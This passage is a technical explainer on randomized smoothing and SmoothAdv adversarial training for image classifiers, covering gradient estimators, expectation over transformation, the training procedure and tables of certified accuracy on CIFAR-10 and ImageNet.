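That looks like a complete cure until one asks how long the true gradient can be when F varies so little. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its squared length is at most Var(F)/σ², which is 0.04 in this example. Both the error and the ceiling on the gradient are proportional to Var(F), so the variance cancels from their ratio:

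$$\frac{\text{squared error}}{\text{squared length of the gradient}}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{d}{m}.$$

For CIFAR-10 with 128 draws, the ratio is at least 24 even with the best baseline. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is then about 0.2 at best. To first order, a perturbation of length 0.5 in the estimated direction therefore lowers G no more than one of length 0.1 in the right direction.

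This limit is geometric, because the Stein estimate, with or without a baseline, is a weighted sum of the m noise vectors and so lies in the subspace they span. A random 128-dimensional subspace of a 3,072-dimensional space contains only about 4% of a typical vector's squared length. Backpropagation has no such restriction, because each backward pass returns slopes in all 3,072 directions. In the linear two-class case, every ∇F_i is a multiple of the weight vector, so the plug-in estimator gets the exact direction from a single draw, while the Stein estimator still needs thousands of draws.

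Reducing the error to the length of the gradient takes at least about d draws per step, or roughly 3,000 on CIFAR-10 and 150,000 on ImageNet. Twenty PGD steps at 3,000 draws each would need 60,000 forward passes, somewhat fewer than the 100,000 that CERTIFY uses on one image. A Stein attack on the hard vote therefore looks practical for evaluating a few hundred CIFAR-10 images, but not for training, where the attack has to run on every image in every epoch.

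Another way to remove the constant part of F is to evaluate the network on mirror-image pairs of noise vectors and use the difference. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) rewrites Stein's lemma as a difference of this kind, but to prove a tighter bound on the slope of the smoothed classifier rather than to attack it. In an attack, mirrored pairs would do about as well as the best baseline without requiring a choice of b, and the d/m limit would still apply.

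Backpropagation does not always give the better estimate. If the network's output is nearly a step function, ∇F_i is almost zero for most draws and huge for the few that land on the boundary, so the plug-in estimate becomes erratic. The sharpness of F does not affect the Stein estimate in this way. For networks trained in the usual way, the backpropagated gradient seems to be better. Burda and colleagues report the same pattern for the original variational autoencoder. They compared two unbiased estimates of the same gradient, and the one that used backpropagated gradients tended to have lower variance.

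Salman and colleagues describe only the plain estimator, without a baseline, so their result is little evidence of how strong a careful version could be. They called it an interesting direction for future work. No prominent work since then seems to have designed lower-variance gradients for attacking smoothed classifiers. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023), which builds on SmoothAdv from four years earlier, uses the plug-in estimator unchanged.

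### How many draws an attack needs

In the attack on the noise-augmented CIFAR-10 models, a single draw per step did worse than ordinary PGD on the base classifier, and the gains from extra draws stopped at m = 128. Salman and colleagues don't explain why one noisy draw should be worse than no noise. The missing weights are part of the reason, but ordinary PGD has no weights either. Distance is another plausible reason. At σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies about 28 units from the clean image, while two independent noisy copies lie about 39 units apart. The gradient at the clean image may therefore be a better guide to the classifier's behavior at fresh noisy copies than the gradient at any one noisy copy. This is only a guess, and nobody appears to have tested it.

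The levelling-off at 128 draws means only that errors in the gradient no longer limit the attack, given 20 steps and these classifiers. The non-convexity of the objective and the difference between the soft score and the vote are among the limits that remain. With 128 draws, 20 steps need 2,560 forward and backward passes for each image, compared with 20 for ordinary PGD.

The measured accuracy also depends on n, the number of noisy copies in the defender's vote. When Salman and colleagues fixed the attack at m = 128 and increased n, accuracy under attack rose because the classifier abstained less often. Two evaluations with the same attack can therefore differ only because one defender took more samples. Their default was n = 100,000, which makes the defence look about as good as it can.

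Attacks on other randomized defences also get stronger as m grows, but the gains level off at different values of m. *DRIFT* (2025) reports tests of a defence that applies random filters to its inputs, under PGD with 5, 10 and 20 samples per step. Accuracy fell with every increase. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, going from 10 to 20 samples lowered accuracy by only about one point. At 8/255, the same change lowered accuracy by more than six points, and the total drop from 5 to 20 samples was about 19 points. So a sample size that looks sufficient against small perturbations may be too small for large ones.

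*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tested an attack that builds adversarial images on one randomized image-cleaning model and then tries them on other defences. Five samples worked much better than one, while ten worked only slightly better than five and took much longer to run. In an attack on a smoothed speech recognizer, *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) settled on 16 backward passes. These figures don't transfer directly to Gaussian smoothing of images, but together they make an evaluation with only one or two samples hard to trust.

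### Expectation over transformation

Attacking an average by sampling it is older than SmoothAdv. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced the method as expectation over transformation in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. An adversarial image that fools a classifier on a computer often stops working once someone prints it and photographs it from another angle. To address this, they optimized the image over a distribution of random transformations t. At each step, they drew several transformations, backpropagated through them and averaged the gradients.

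The transformations for flat images were rescaling, rotation, brightness changes, translation and added Gaussian noise. Smoothing is the special case in which Gaussian noise is the only transformation. The attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class for each of 1,000 ImageNet images, and the classifier returned that class on an average of 96.4% of random transformations. The classifier also labeled a 3D-printed turtle with an adversarial texture as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

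Their objective, like the averaged loss that Salman and colleagues rejected, puts the logarithm inside the average. This is sound because the objective raises the probability of a chosen wrong class y_t. The average of log P(y_t) is a lower bound on the logarithm of the average probability, so pushing up the bound guarantees a high average. SmoothAdv pushes down the probability of the true class, and pushing down a lower bound doesn't guarantee a low average. An attack that steered a smoothed classifier toward a particular wrong label could also keep the logarithm inside, though it would then aim for a high probability of that label on nearly every draw, which is more than necessary.

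*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) applied the method to defences that randomize their inputs. Such defences had looked strong partly because the gradient from one random pass is a poor guide to the next. The paper's version averages the classifier's output directly and uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. With Gaussian noise as the transformation and F as the output, this gives the SmoothAdv gradient up to a positive factor, which explains why a reviewer found the two methods so close. *Stochastic Security* (2020), an attack and defence study of another classifier that averages over random passes, also takes the loss of a finite-sample average, but it averages logits instead of probabilities.

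### Why SmoothAdv reuses its noise

The one real difference in procedure is how often the attack draws new samples. Athalye and colleagues drew new transformations at every step. In their 3D experiments they reused up to 80% of each batch of 40 viewpoints, leaving at least 8 new ones per step, but only because new viewpoints took a lot of computation. In their training procedure, Salman and colleagues draw η₁, …, η_m once per image and keep them for every step of the attack.

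The stated reason for reusing the noise draws is that, intuitively, it "helps to stabilize the attack process". Fixing the draws makes the plug-in loss a deterministic function of x′, so PGD climbs the same function at every step and the progress of one step carries over to the next. Fresh draws change the function at each step. The resulting random errors would average out over hundreds of steps of shrinking size, but SmoothAdv's training attacks take at most ten steps of constant length, so little averaging can occur.

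Reusing the same noise vectors at every step can make the attack overfit to them. A perturbation that maximises the loss on eight particular noise vectors exploits their peculiarities and will usually do less damage on fresh noise. Overfitting is most extreme at m = 1, where the attack is ordinary PGD on the base classifier, started from one noisy copy of the image. Reuse would be worse for the Stein estimator, because every step would stay inside the same m-dimensional subspace and later steps could not move in directions that the first one missed.

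Salman and colleagues report no experiment comparing reused with fresh draws, so the case for reuse rests on the intuition. Overfitting is less of a concern with m = 128 draws than in training, where the compute needed to run the network on every draw limited them to eight or fewer, and to one on ImageNet.

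## How does SmoothAdv training work, step by step?

SmoothAdv training alternates between attacking the soft smoothed classifier and updating the network's weights on noisy copies of the attacked images. Salman and colleagues used the same architectures, batch sizes and learning-rate schedules as Cohen and colleagues to allow a direct comparison.

### One minibatch

For each image x with label y in the batch, the published pseudocode does the following:

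1. Draw m noise vectors η₁, …, η_m with standard deviation σ.
2. Set the attacked image x̂ equal to x.
3. Take T attack steps. Each one runs the network on the m copies x̂ + η₁, …, x̂ + η_m, computes the plug-in gradient from them and moves x̂.
4. Add the same m noise vectors to the final x̂ and give each of the resulting m inputs the true label y.

Training then updates the network once, in the ordinary way, on all the noisy inputs from the batch. Because step 4 reuses the noise from the attack, the network trains on the same noisy copies that the attack was making harder to classify.

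If the attack radius ε is zero, x̂ equals x and the procedure is noise augmentation with m copies of each image. So for the same m, σ and number of epochs, any gain over noise augmentation must come from the shift from x to x̂.

That shift has a length of at most 2 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 28 for the noise at σ = 0.5, but it matters because the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5 along any single direction. A shift of length 0.5 toward the decision boundary, the most harmful direction, therefore moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by one standard deviation.

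### Settings

The PGD version uses a constant step size of 2ε/T, so the steps add up to twice the attack radius ε. With T = 10, five steps in a straight line would reach the edge of the ball, and the other five can move along it. With T = 1, the setting for PGD on ImageNet, the single step has length 2ε and the projection shortens it to ε.

Salman and colleagues set ε to zero during the first epoch, raised it linearly over the first ten epochs and then held it constant. They don't give a reason, but presumably the network has to learn something about noisy images before an attack on it is informative.

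| Setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Noise level σ | 0.12, 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 |
| Attack radius ε | 0.25, 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 | 0.5, 1.0, 2.0, 4.0 |
| Noise samples m | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1 |
| Attack steps T | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 1 (PGD) or 2 (DDN) |
| Epochs | 150 | 90 |

Networks usually receive standardised images, which are made by subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, about 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues standardise in the network's first layer, after adding the noise and the adversarial perturbation, so σ, ε and the certified radius are in the original pixel units. If they had added the noise and perturbation to standardised images, the same values of σ, ε and the radius would be about five times smaller in pixel units.

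### One image through one update

A toy network makes the steps concrete. Suppose that an image has two pixels with brightnesses a and b, and that the network gives the true class the probability

$$F_y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=2\max(a,b)-1.$$

The base classifier predicts the true class whenever the brighter pixel exceeds 0.5. In this example, x = (1.0, 0.8), σ = 0.25, ε = 0.5, m = 2 and T = 2, so each step has length 0.5. The two noise draws are η₁ = (0.2, −0.3) and η₂ = (0.1, 0.1).

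The noisy copies are (1.2, 0.5) and (1.1, 0.9). The first pixel is brighter in both, so the first gradient step darkens only that pixel. It moves x̂ to (0.5, 0.8), on the edge of the ball.

Adding the same noise now gives the copies (0.7, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.9). The classifier's output on the second copy depends on the second pixel, which the first step didn't change, so the new gradient step darkens both pixels. The step ends at about (0.13, 0.47), 0.93 away from x, and the projection moves the point back to (0.53, 0.62).

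| Stage | x̂ | F_y on copy 1 | F_y on copy 2 | SmoothAdv loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1.00, 0.80) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| After step 1 | (0.50, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| After step 2 | (0.53, 0.62) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The attack has not changed either vote, but PGD returns the hardest point it has reached whether or not the label changed, and the network trains on that point.

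In the weight update, the trainable weights are the 2 and the 1 in the formula for z. One gradient step on the two attacked copies, with a learning rate of 0.1, changes them to 2.028 and 0.961. This lowers the brightness at which the base classifier changes its prediction from 0.500 to 0.474. The same step on the unattacked copies, which is what noise augmentation would do, lowers it only to 0.483, because the network already does well on those copies, so the gradient is smaller.

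The certificate depends on the vote at the clean image, where the base classifier is wrong only when the noise pushes both pixels below the threshold. Computing that probability exactly gives a certified radius of 0.698 before the update, 0.720 after the noise-augmentation step and 0.732 after the SmoothAdv step. These figures come from one step on a made-up network, chosen to keep the arithmetic short, and a real network has no such simple threshold.

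### The attack and the weight update use different losses

The attack raises the loss of the averaged probability. The weight update lowers the average of the per-copy losses, because it treats the m noisy copies as separate training examples. Writing F_i for the probability that the network gives the true class on copy i, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\underbrace{-\log\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m F_i}_{\text{attack}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m-\log F_i}_{\text{weight update}}.$$

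The update therefore minimises an upper bound on the smoothed loss at x̂. In the toy example, the bound is almost equal to the loss because F_i is about 0.61 on both copies. The gap is larger when the copies disagree: if F_i is 0.9 on one copy and 0.1 on the other, the smoothed loss is 0.69 and the bound is 1.20.

The averaged loss misleads an attacker, who tries to raise it, but it is safe for the weight update, which lowers this upper bound on the smoothed loss. It also changes how much the network learns from each copy. The copy with F_i = 0.1 has a tenth of the weight under the smoothed loss and half under the averaged loss. Equal weights seem sensible because the certificate counts every vote equally, though Salman and colleagues do not report training on the smoothed loss for comparison.

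The bound holds only at the x̂ that the attack found. A few steps of PGD may not find the worst point in the ball, so a low training loss doesn't mean that the smoothed loss is low everywhere within ε of x.

### The DDN variant

PGD searches for the image with the highest loss within a fixed distance. Salman and colleagues also trained with decoupled direction and norm (DDN), an attack by Rony and others that searches for the nearest misclassified image. Salman and colleagues replaced DDN's gradient with the plug-in gradient of the smoothed loss.

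DDN adjusts the perturbation's direction and length separately. Each step first adds a multiple of the normalised gradient to the perturbation, which turns it toward higher loss. It then makes the perturbation 5% shorter if the current image already fools the classifier and 5% longer if not, so the perturbed image stays near the decision boundary. In principle, DDN leaves an image unchanged if the classifier already gets it wrong, because the image is its own nearest adversarial example, while PGD would push it further.

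The stated settings are a starting length of 1, a step size that falls from 1 to 0.01 over the attack, and ε as the cap on the length. These settings can't fully explain the reported results. With 5% growth per step, the length reaches only 1.10 after two steps and 1.63 after ten, so raising the cap from 1.0 to 2.0 should change very little. Yet at σ = 0.25 with two steps, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 64% for ε = 1.0 and 53% for ε = 2.0. The starting length probably grew with ε in the actual runs.

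The two variants produced quite different classifiers. These are certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, at σ = 0.5 with T = 2 and m = 1:

| Attack | ε | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.25 | 66 | 44 | 25 | 12 |
| PGD | 2.0 | 63 | 44 | 28 | 15 |
| DDN | 0.25 | 64 | 46 | 30 | 15 |
| DDN | 2.0 | 47 | 41 | 35 | 26 |

Increasing ε eightfold barely changed the result for PGD, but for DDN it lowered clean accuracy by 17 points and raised accuracy at radius 1.5 by 11 points. The pattern was the same with four and six steps. Salman and colleagues do not explain the difference. DDN's search for the nearest adversarial example is an unlikely cause, because the perturbation's length can change by only about 10% in two steps.

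The ranking also depends on the dataset. On ImageNet, the best PGD model reached 37% at radius 1.5 and the best DDN model reached 34%. At radius 0.5, DDN was ahead, 56% to 54%. These figures come from 500 test images, so gaps of two or three points mean little.

### Why training against an attack can raise a proved radius

SmoothAdv trains on noisy copies of the attacked image, but CERTIFY counts votes over noisy copies of the clean image, so it is not obvious that this training should help certification.

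The Lipschitz bound behind the certificate connects the two points. Let p(x) be the share of votes for the true class at x, and let r(x) = σΦ⁻¹(p(x)), which is the certified radius whenever it is positive. Since r can change by at most the distance moved, r(x) and r(x̂) differ by at most ε. If the attack did lower the vote share, then

$$r(\hat x)\;\le\;r(x)\;\le\;r(\hat x)+\epsilon.$$

Suppose that σ and ε are both 0.5 and that training gets the vote share at x̂ up to 90%. Then r(x̂) is 0.64, and the certified radius at the clean image lies between 0.64 and 1.14. Training that raises the vote at the attacked point therefore raises a floor under the certificate. (The floor assumes that the attack lowered the hard vote. SmoothAdv lowers the soft score, which usually but not always has that effect.)

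The base classifier determines where the certificate falls in this range. A two-class linear classifier gives the upper end. Its certified radius is the distance D from x to the decision boundary, and smoothing does not change its labels at any σ, as Cohen and colleagues prove. The attack moves x a distance ε straight toward the boundary, so r(x̂) = D − ε. Moving the boundary 0.1 farther from x adds 0.1 to the certified radius.

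The linear case also shows why the attack speeds up learning. With D = 0.6 and σ = 0.5, the base classifier mislabels 11.5% of the noisy copies of x, and 42% after an attack of length 0.5. Training on either set moves the boundary away from x, but training on the attacked copies moves it much faster.

For some inputs, SmoothAdv is the same as noise augmentation. Cohen and colleagues' one-dimensional example of an overly pessimistic certificate contains such an input. Take σ = 1 and a base classifier that gives the wrong label within 0.61 of the origin and the right one everywhere else. At the origin, the base classifier labels 54% of the noisy copies correctly, and moving in either direction raises that share. The smoothed classifier is therefore right everywhere, but its certified radius at the origin is only 0.1. The gradient at the origin is zero, so an attack that starts there doesn't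 move, and SmoothAdv trains on the same noisy copies as noise augmentation. This training still helps, because the base classifier mislabels 46% of those copies.

Neural networks fall somewhere in between, and no theorem establishes where. A weight update that helps at x̂ is also not guaranteed to help at x or at other images. The DDN model with ε = 2.0 classified far fewer clean images correctly than the one with ε = 0.25, so for many images the vote at the clean point got worse. Salman and colleagues write that their training objective aligns with the certification objective. That fairly describes the intention, but the certificate depends on the hard vote at x, while the training loss depends on soft scores at x̂. The evidence that SmoothAdv raises certificates for networks comes from experiments.

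### Attacking the base classifier instead

Salman and colleagues compared SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10 with two simpler baselines, which attack the base classifier during training and smooth it afterwards. Both baselines attacked the clean image with PGD. One trained on the attacked image without noise, and the other added Gaussian noise to it before training. All three methods used T = 2 and m = 1, with σ from 0.12 to 1.0 and ε from 0.25 to 2.0. For each radius, Salman and colleagues plotted the best certified accuracy that each method reached anywhere in this grid.

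SmoothAdv performed best overall, and Salman and colleagues call its lead over ordinary adversarial training noticeable. The baseline without noise is at a clear disadvantage because its training images lie within 2.0 of natural ones, whereas the noisy copies used in the vote lie about 7 away even at σ = 0.12.

The baseline with noise is more informative, and it differs from SmoothAdv in where it computes the attack. SmoothAdv attacks the noisy copy x + η and trains on the attacked copy. The baseline attacks x and then adds noise, so the network trains on a noisy copy that the perturbation was not computed for. The two attack objectives coincide at m = 1, so this comparison cannot show which objective is better.

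With a single noise sample, SmoothAdv was weaker than ordinary PGD as an attack on finished models but gave better certificates as a training method. A possible explanation is that an attack overfitted to one draw works less well on fresh noise, whereas in training it only has to make the current noisy copy hard for the network. Over 150 epochs, each image also comes with 150 different draws. This explanation fits the results, but Salman and colleagues did not test it, which they could have done by drawing fresh noise between the attack and the weight update.

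A two-step attack with one noise sample is a weak form of SmoothAdv, so its advantage in this comparison can't have been large everywhere. With PGD, its best certified accuracies at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 were 50%, 28% and 12%, against 43%, 23% and 10% for noise augmentation. At each radius, the best SmoothAdv result was also picked from 16 models, and the best noise-augmentation result from only four. The two papers' figures for the noise-augmented models differ by up to two points, so the gap at radius 2.0 is no bigger than that difference.

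## How much does SmoothAdv raise certified accuracy over noise augmentation?

In 2019, SmoothAdv raised the best certified accuracies by 11 to 16 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 7 to 11 points on ImageNet. Salman and colleagues used the same networks as Cohen and colleagues, ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 500 of the ImageNet test images. Noise augmentation was the natural baseline because it outperformed every other certified ℓ2 defence that worked on large networks at the time.

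These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Training | r = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 17 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| SmoothAdv | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 | 33 | 29 | 24 | 18 | 16 |

And these are the figures for ImageNet, with the clean accuracy of the model behind each one:

| Training | r = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
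|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Its clean accuracy | 67 | 57 | 57 | 44 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| SmoothAdv | 56 | 45 | 38 | 28 | 26 | 20 | 17 |
| Its clean accuracy | 65 | 55 | 55 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 35 |

The SmoothAdv models are more robust than the noise-augmented ones, not merely easier to certify. Salman and colleagues attacked the noise-augmented CIFAR-10 models with the SmoothAdv attack, using 128 noise samples, and the accuracy that remained was lower than the certified accuracy of the SmoothAdv models. This shows a real difference in robustness because accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy and certified accuracy is a lower bound.

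### The best model at each radius

Each row of certified accuracies is an upper envelope, meaning that Salman and colleagues took the model with the highest certified accuracy at each radius. On CIFAR-10, they chose from 640 combinations of σ, ε, T, m and attack type for SmoothAdv and from four models for noise augmentation. On ImageNet, they chose from 24 combinations for SmoothAdv and three models for noise augmentation.

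No single model achieves all the certified accuracies in the row. The 73% at radius 0.25 comes from a model with σ = 0.12, which cannot certify any radius above 0.46, so its certified accuracy is zero in every other column. The 16% at radius 2.25 comes from a model with σ = 1.0, which labels only 44% of clean images correctly. Anyone who deploys a smoothed classifier must choose one noise level and therefore gets only one model's results.

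Choosing the best of many models on the test set also favours the method with more models. The effect is small on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error on a certified accuracy is at most half a point, so picking the highest-scoring of several similar models might account for a point or two of the 11- to 16-point gains. On ImageNet, 500 images give a sampling error of about two points, and the 7-point gain at radius 0.5 amounts to 35 images. Salman and colleagues' headline figures at some ImageNet radii are also one or two points above the best value in their own list of individual models (45% against 43% at radius 1.0, for instance), and they do not explain the difference.

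The envelope also compares models with different noise levels. On CIFAR-10, at radii up to 1.75, the best SmoothAdv model uses half the σ of the best noise-augmented model. At radius 0.75, for example, SmoothAdv reaches 48% certified accuracy at σ = 0.25, with 75% clean accuracy, while noise augmentation reaches 32% at σ = 0.5, with 66% clean accuracy. The lower σ is an advantage because it reduces clean accuracy less. At radii 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, two noise levels give nearly the same result for noise augmentation, so the twofold difference in σ there is partly due to rounding. On ImageNet, the best models of both kinds use the same σ at every radius.

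SmoothAdv's gain at large radii on CIFAR-10 depends on which baseline figures are used. In the headline results, noise augmentation has certified accuracies of 13%, 10%, 7% and 4% at radii 1.5 to 2.25. In the appendix, Salman and colleagues list 14%, 12%, 10% and 8% for the same kind of model at σ = 1.0. At radius 2.25, SmoothAdv quadruples the headline baseline but only doubles the appendix one.

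At radius 2.25, both baseline figures are lower than a classifier that ignores the image would score. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a network that always returns the same label is right on 10% of the test set. Its votes are unanimous, so it certifies that 10% at every radius up to 3.8σ. One SmoothAdv run at σ = 1.0 seems to have collapsed in this way, because it scored 10% at every radius. SmoothAdv's 16% is only six points above this level.

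### The same noise level for both methods

A fairer comparison fixes σ and uses one model per noise level. The SmoothAdv rows below all use PGD with T = 10, m = 8 and ε = 1.0, and the noise-augmented rows are from the same appendix.

| σ | Training | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Noise augmentation | 81 | 59 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | SmoothAdv | 78 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
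| 0.25 | Noise augmentation | 75 | 60 | 43 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 74 | 67 | 57 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Noise augmentation | 65 | 55 | 41 | 32 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.50 | SmoothAdv | 64 | 57 | 49 | 41 | 34 | 22 | 0 |
| 1.00 | Noise augmentation | 47 | 39 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 | 10 |
| 1.00 | SmoothAdv | 50 | 44 | 38 | 34 | 29 | 20 | 13 |

At σ = 0.5, SmoothAdv raises certified accuracy over noise augmentation from 23% to 34% at radius 1.0 and more than doubles it at radius 1.5, while clean accuracy falls by one point. At the three lower noise levels, SmoothAdv gives no gain at radius 0, and the gain grows at each larger radius in the table. At σ = 1.0, the gain varies less with radius. It ranges from three to seven points and peaks near radius 1.0. The gain probably grows with radius at the lower noise levels because the attack mainly helps by increasing the vote for the right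 label, for example from 70% to 90%, which lengthens the certified radius of images that were already labeled correctly.

Salman and colleagues do not report the average certified radius, but the certified accuracies they list give a rough estimate of it. At σ = 0.5, the area under the certified-accuracy curve, computed in radius steps of 0.25, is about 0.53 for noise augmentation and 0.69 for SmoothAdv, a 30% increase.

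### Which attack produced which figures

The CIFAR-10 listings contradict each other on which runs used PGD and which used DDN. One group of listings varies the number of steps T with m fixed at 1, and another varies m. Where they overlap, at m = 1, the same numbers appear with the PGD and DDN labels swapped.

The naming in the second group is probably the right one. PGD's results should depend strongly on ε, while DDN changes the length of its perturbation too slowly for the cap ε to matter much. The ImageNet results fit this pattern. At σ = 0.25, raising ε from 0.5 to 4.0 lowered the clean accuracy of the PGD models from 63% to 49%, while the DDN models stayed between 65% and 67%. The CIFAR-10 results fit it only under the second naming, which the table above and everything below use.

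If that is right, the names DDN and PGD are swapped in the CIFAR-10 comparison at σ = 0.5, T = 2 and m = 1, where DDN's results seemed to depend on ε and PGD's did not. The two-step, one-sample PGD models would then be better than they seemed, with best certified accuracies of 53%, 35% and 18% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, rather than 50%, 28% and 12%. Salman and colleagues call the lead over ordinary adversarial training noticeable, which fits the higher figures better.

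### Is the gain due to the attack?

SmoothAdv and the published baseline differ in more than the attack. With m = 8, SmoothAdv trains on eight noisy copies of every image per epoch, while the baseline trains on one. Salman and colleagues also changed the number of CIFAR-10 epochs to 150. They do not report noise augmentation with eight copies and 150 epochs, which would isolate the effect of the attack.

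The closest thing to it is a run with a very small attack. All three models below use σ = 0.5, and the two SmoothAdv models use PGD with T = 10 and m = 8.

| Training | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 65 | 55 | 41 | 32 | 23 | 9 |
| SmoothAdv, ε = 0.25 | 68 | 58 | 48 | 37 | 27 | 10 |
| SmoothAdv, ε = 1.0 | 64 | 57 | 49 | 41 | 34 | 22 |

At radius 0.5, the small attack raises certified accuracy by seven points and the large one by eight. At radius 1.5, the small attack adds one point and the large one adds thirteen, so the gain at large radii depends on the strength of the attack. The gain at small radii might come largely from the extra noisy copies and different training time, or even a weak attack might help, and these figures are not enough to tell which. A noise-augmentation baseline with the same number of copies would probably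 score a few points higher at small radii than the one in the headline table.

### The attack radius

Salman and colleagues found that a larger ε lowers certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones. The listing shows where the trade stops paying. These are PGD models on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, T = 2 and m = 4:

| Training | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 75 | 60 | 43 | 27 |
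| SmoothAdv, ε = 0.25 | 79 | 66 | 52 | 37 |
| SmoothAdv, ε = 0.5 | 76 | 66 | 56 | 42 |
| SmoothAdv, ε = 1.0 | 72 | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| SmoothAdv, ε = 2.0 | 60 | 56 | 50 | 44 |

Raising ε from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy by seven points and raises certified accuracy at radius 0.75 by nine. Raising ε further to 2.0 lowers clean accuracy by another twelve points and reduces certified accuracy at every radius in the table. No certified radius at this σ can exceed 0.95, so certified accuracy doesn't reflect any robustness the model learns beyond that radius.

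An oversized ε does more harm at σ = 0.12. With T = 2 and m = 1, the model trained with ε = 2.0 had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.25, ten points below plain noise augmentation, and a clean accuracy of 54%, compared with 81% for noise augmentation. At σ = 1.0, ε = 2.0 is a good choice. With T = 10 and m = 2, raising ε from 1.0 to 2.0 lowered clean accuracy from 47% to 45% but raised certified accuracy at radius 2.25 from 14% to 17%. The best ε therefore grows with σ, and in these listings it is usually between 2σ and 4σ.

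A plausible reason for the loss at small radii is that some images lie close to images of other classes in the network's representation. The network then cannot learn to predict the true label everywhere within ε of such an image, and ends up misclassifying it. It can do so for images with a large margin, which are the ones that contribute to certified accuracy at large radii.

A single ε does not suit every image. In *SmoothMix*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) argue that a fixed ball is too restrictive for smoothed classifiers, particularly on inputs whose certified radius already exceeds ε, and their method drops it. No perturbation inside the ball can change the label of such an input, so training on it can only strengthen a prediction that is already certified at ε.

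### More noise samples and more steps

Salman and colleagues report that models trained with more noise samples tend to have higher certified accuracies. The benefit is uneven across radii. These PGD models have σ = 0.5, ε = 2.0 and T = 2:

| m | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 45 | 41 | 39 | 35 | 31 | 26 | 23 |
| 4 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 41 | 36 | 32 | 27 | 21 |
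| 8 | 57 | 51 | 46 | 42 | 38 | 32 | 28 | 22 |

Increasing the number of noise samples from one to eight raises clean accuracy by ten points and certified accuracy by five or six points at radii up to 0.5. Beyond radius 1.0 the gain is only a point or two, and at 1.75 there is none. The extra samples mostly recover accuracy that training with a large ε loses at small radii.

That is a little surprising if more samples are meant to improve the attack, because a stronger attack should act like a larger ε and shift accuracy toward large radii. One explanation is that an attack on a single noisy copy overfits to that copy and produces an unrealistically hard training image, which lowers clean accuracy with no benefit. An attack on eight copies has to find a perturbation that hurts all of them, so each copy on its own is easier to classify. Another explanation is that the network sees eight times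 as much data. Salman and colleagues did not test which explanation is right, but a run that uses eight copies for the weight update and one for the attack would do so.

Adding attack steps barely raises certified accuracy. With σ = 0.5, ε = 2.0 and m = 1, certified accuracies at radii 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 are 47%, 41%, 35% and 26% for T = 2, and 49%, 42%, 35% and 26% for T = 10. For a fixed amount of computation, adding noise samples seems more useful than adding steps, at least in this range.

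Large settings also carry some risk. Three of the listed PGD runs with m = 4 or 8 ended at chance level, about 10% at every radius. One of them used T = 10, m = 8, ε = 2.0 and σ = 0.5, which one would otherwise expect to be among the best settings at large radii. Salman and colleagues do not comment on these failures. They also did not repeat runs with different random seeds, so their results don't show how often this happens.

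### Fewer abstentions, but more wrong labels

SmoothAdv models abstain much less often than models trained with noise augmentation. On CIFAR-10, the best noise-augmented model at radius 1.0 abstains on 29.5% of inputs, while the best SmoothAdv model abstains on 5.8%. Part of this difference comes from the noise level σ, which is 1.0 for the first model and 0.5 for the second, but at equal σ SmoothAdv still cuts the abstention rate by more than half.

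Whether the abstentions became right or wrong labels matters as much. Every test image gets the right label, a wrong label or an abstention, so subtracting the shares of right labels and abstentions from 100% gives the share of wrong labels. The table shows this calculation for the best models at selected radii, in percent.

| σ | Training | Right label | Abstained | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
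| 0.25 | Noise augmentation | 77 | 8 | 15 |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 75 | 3 | 22 |
| 0.50 | Noise augmentation | 66 | 15 | 19 |
| 0.50 | SmoothAdv | 57 | 6 | 37 |
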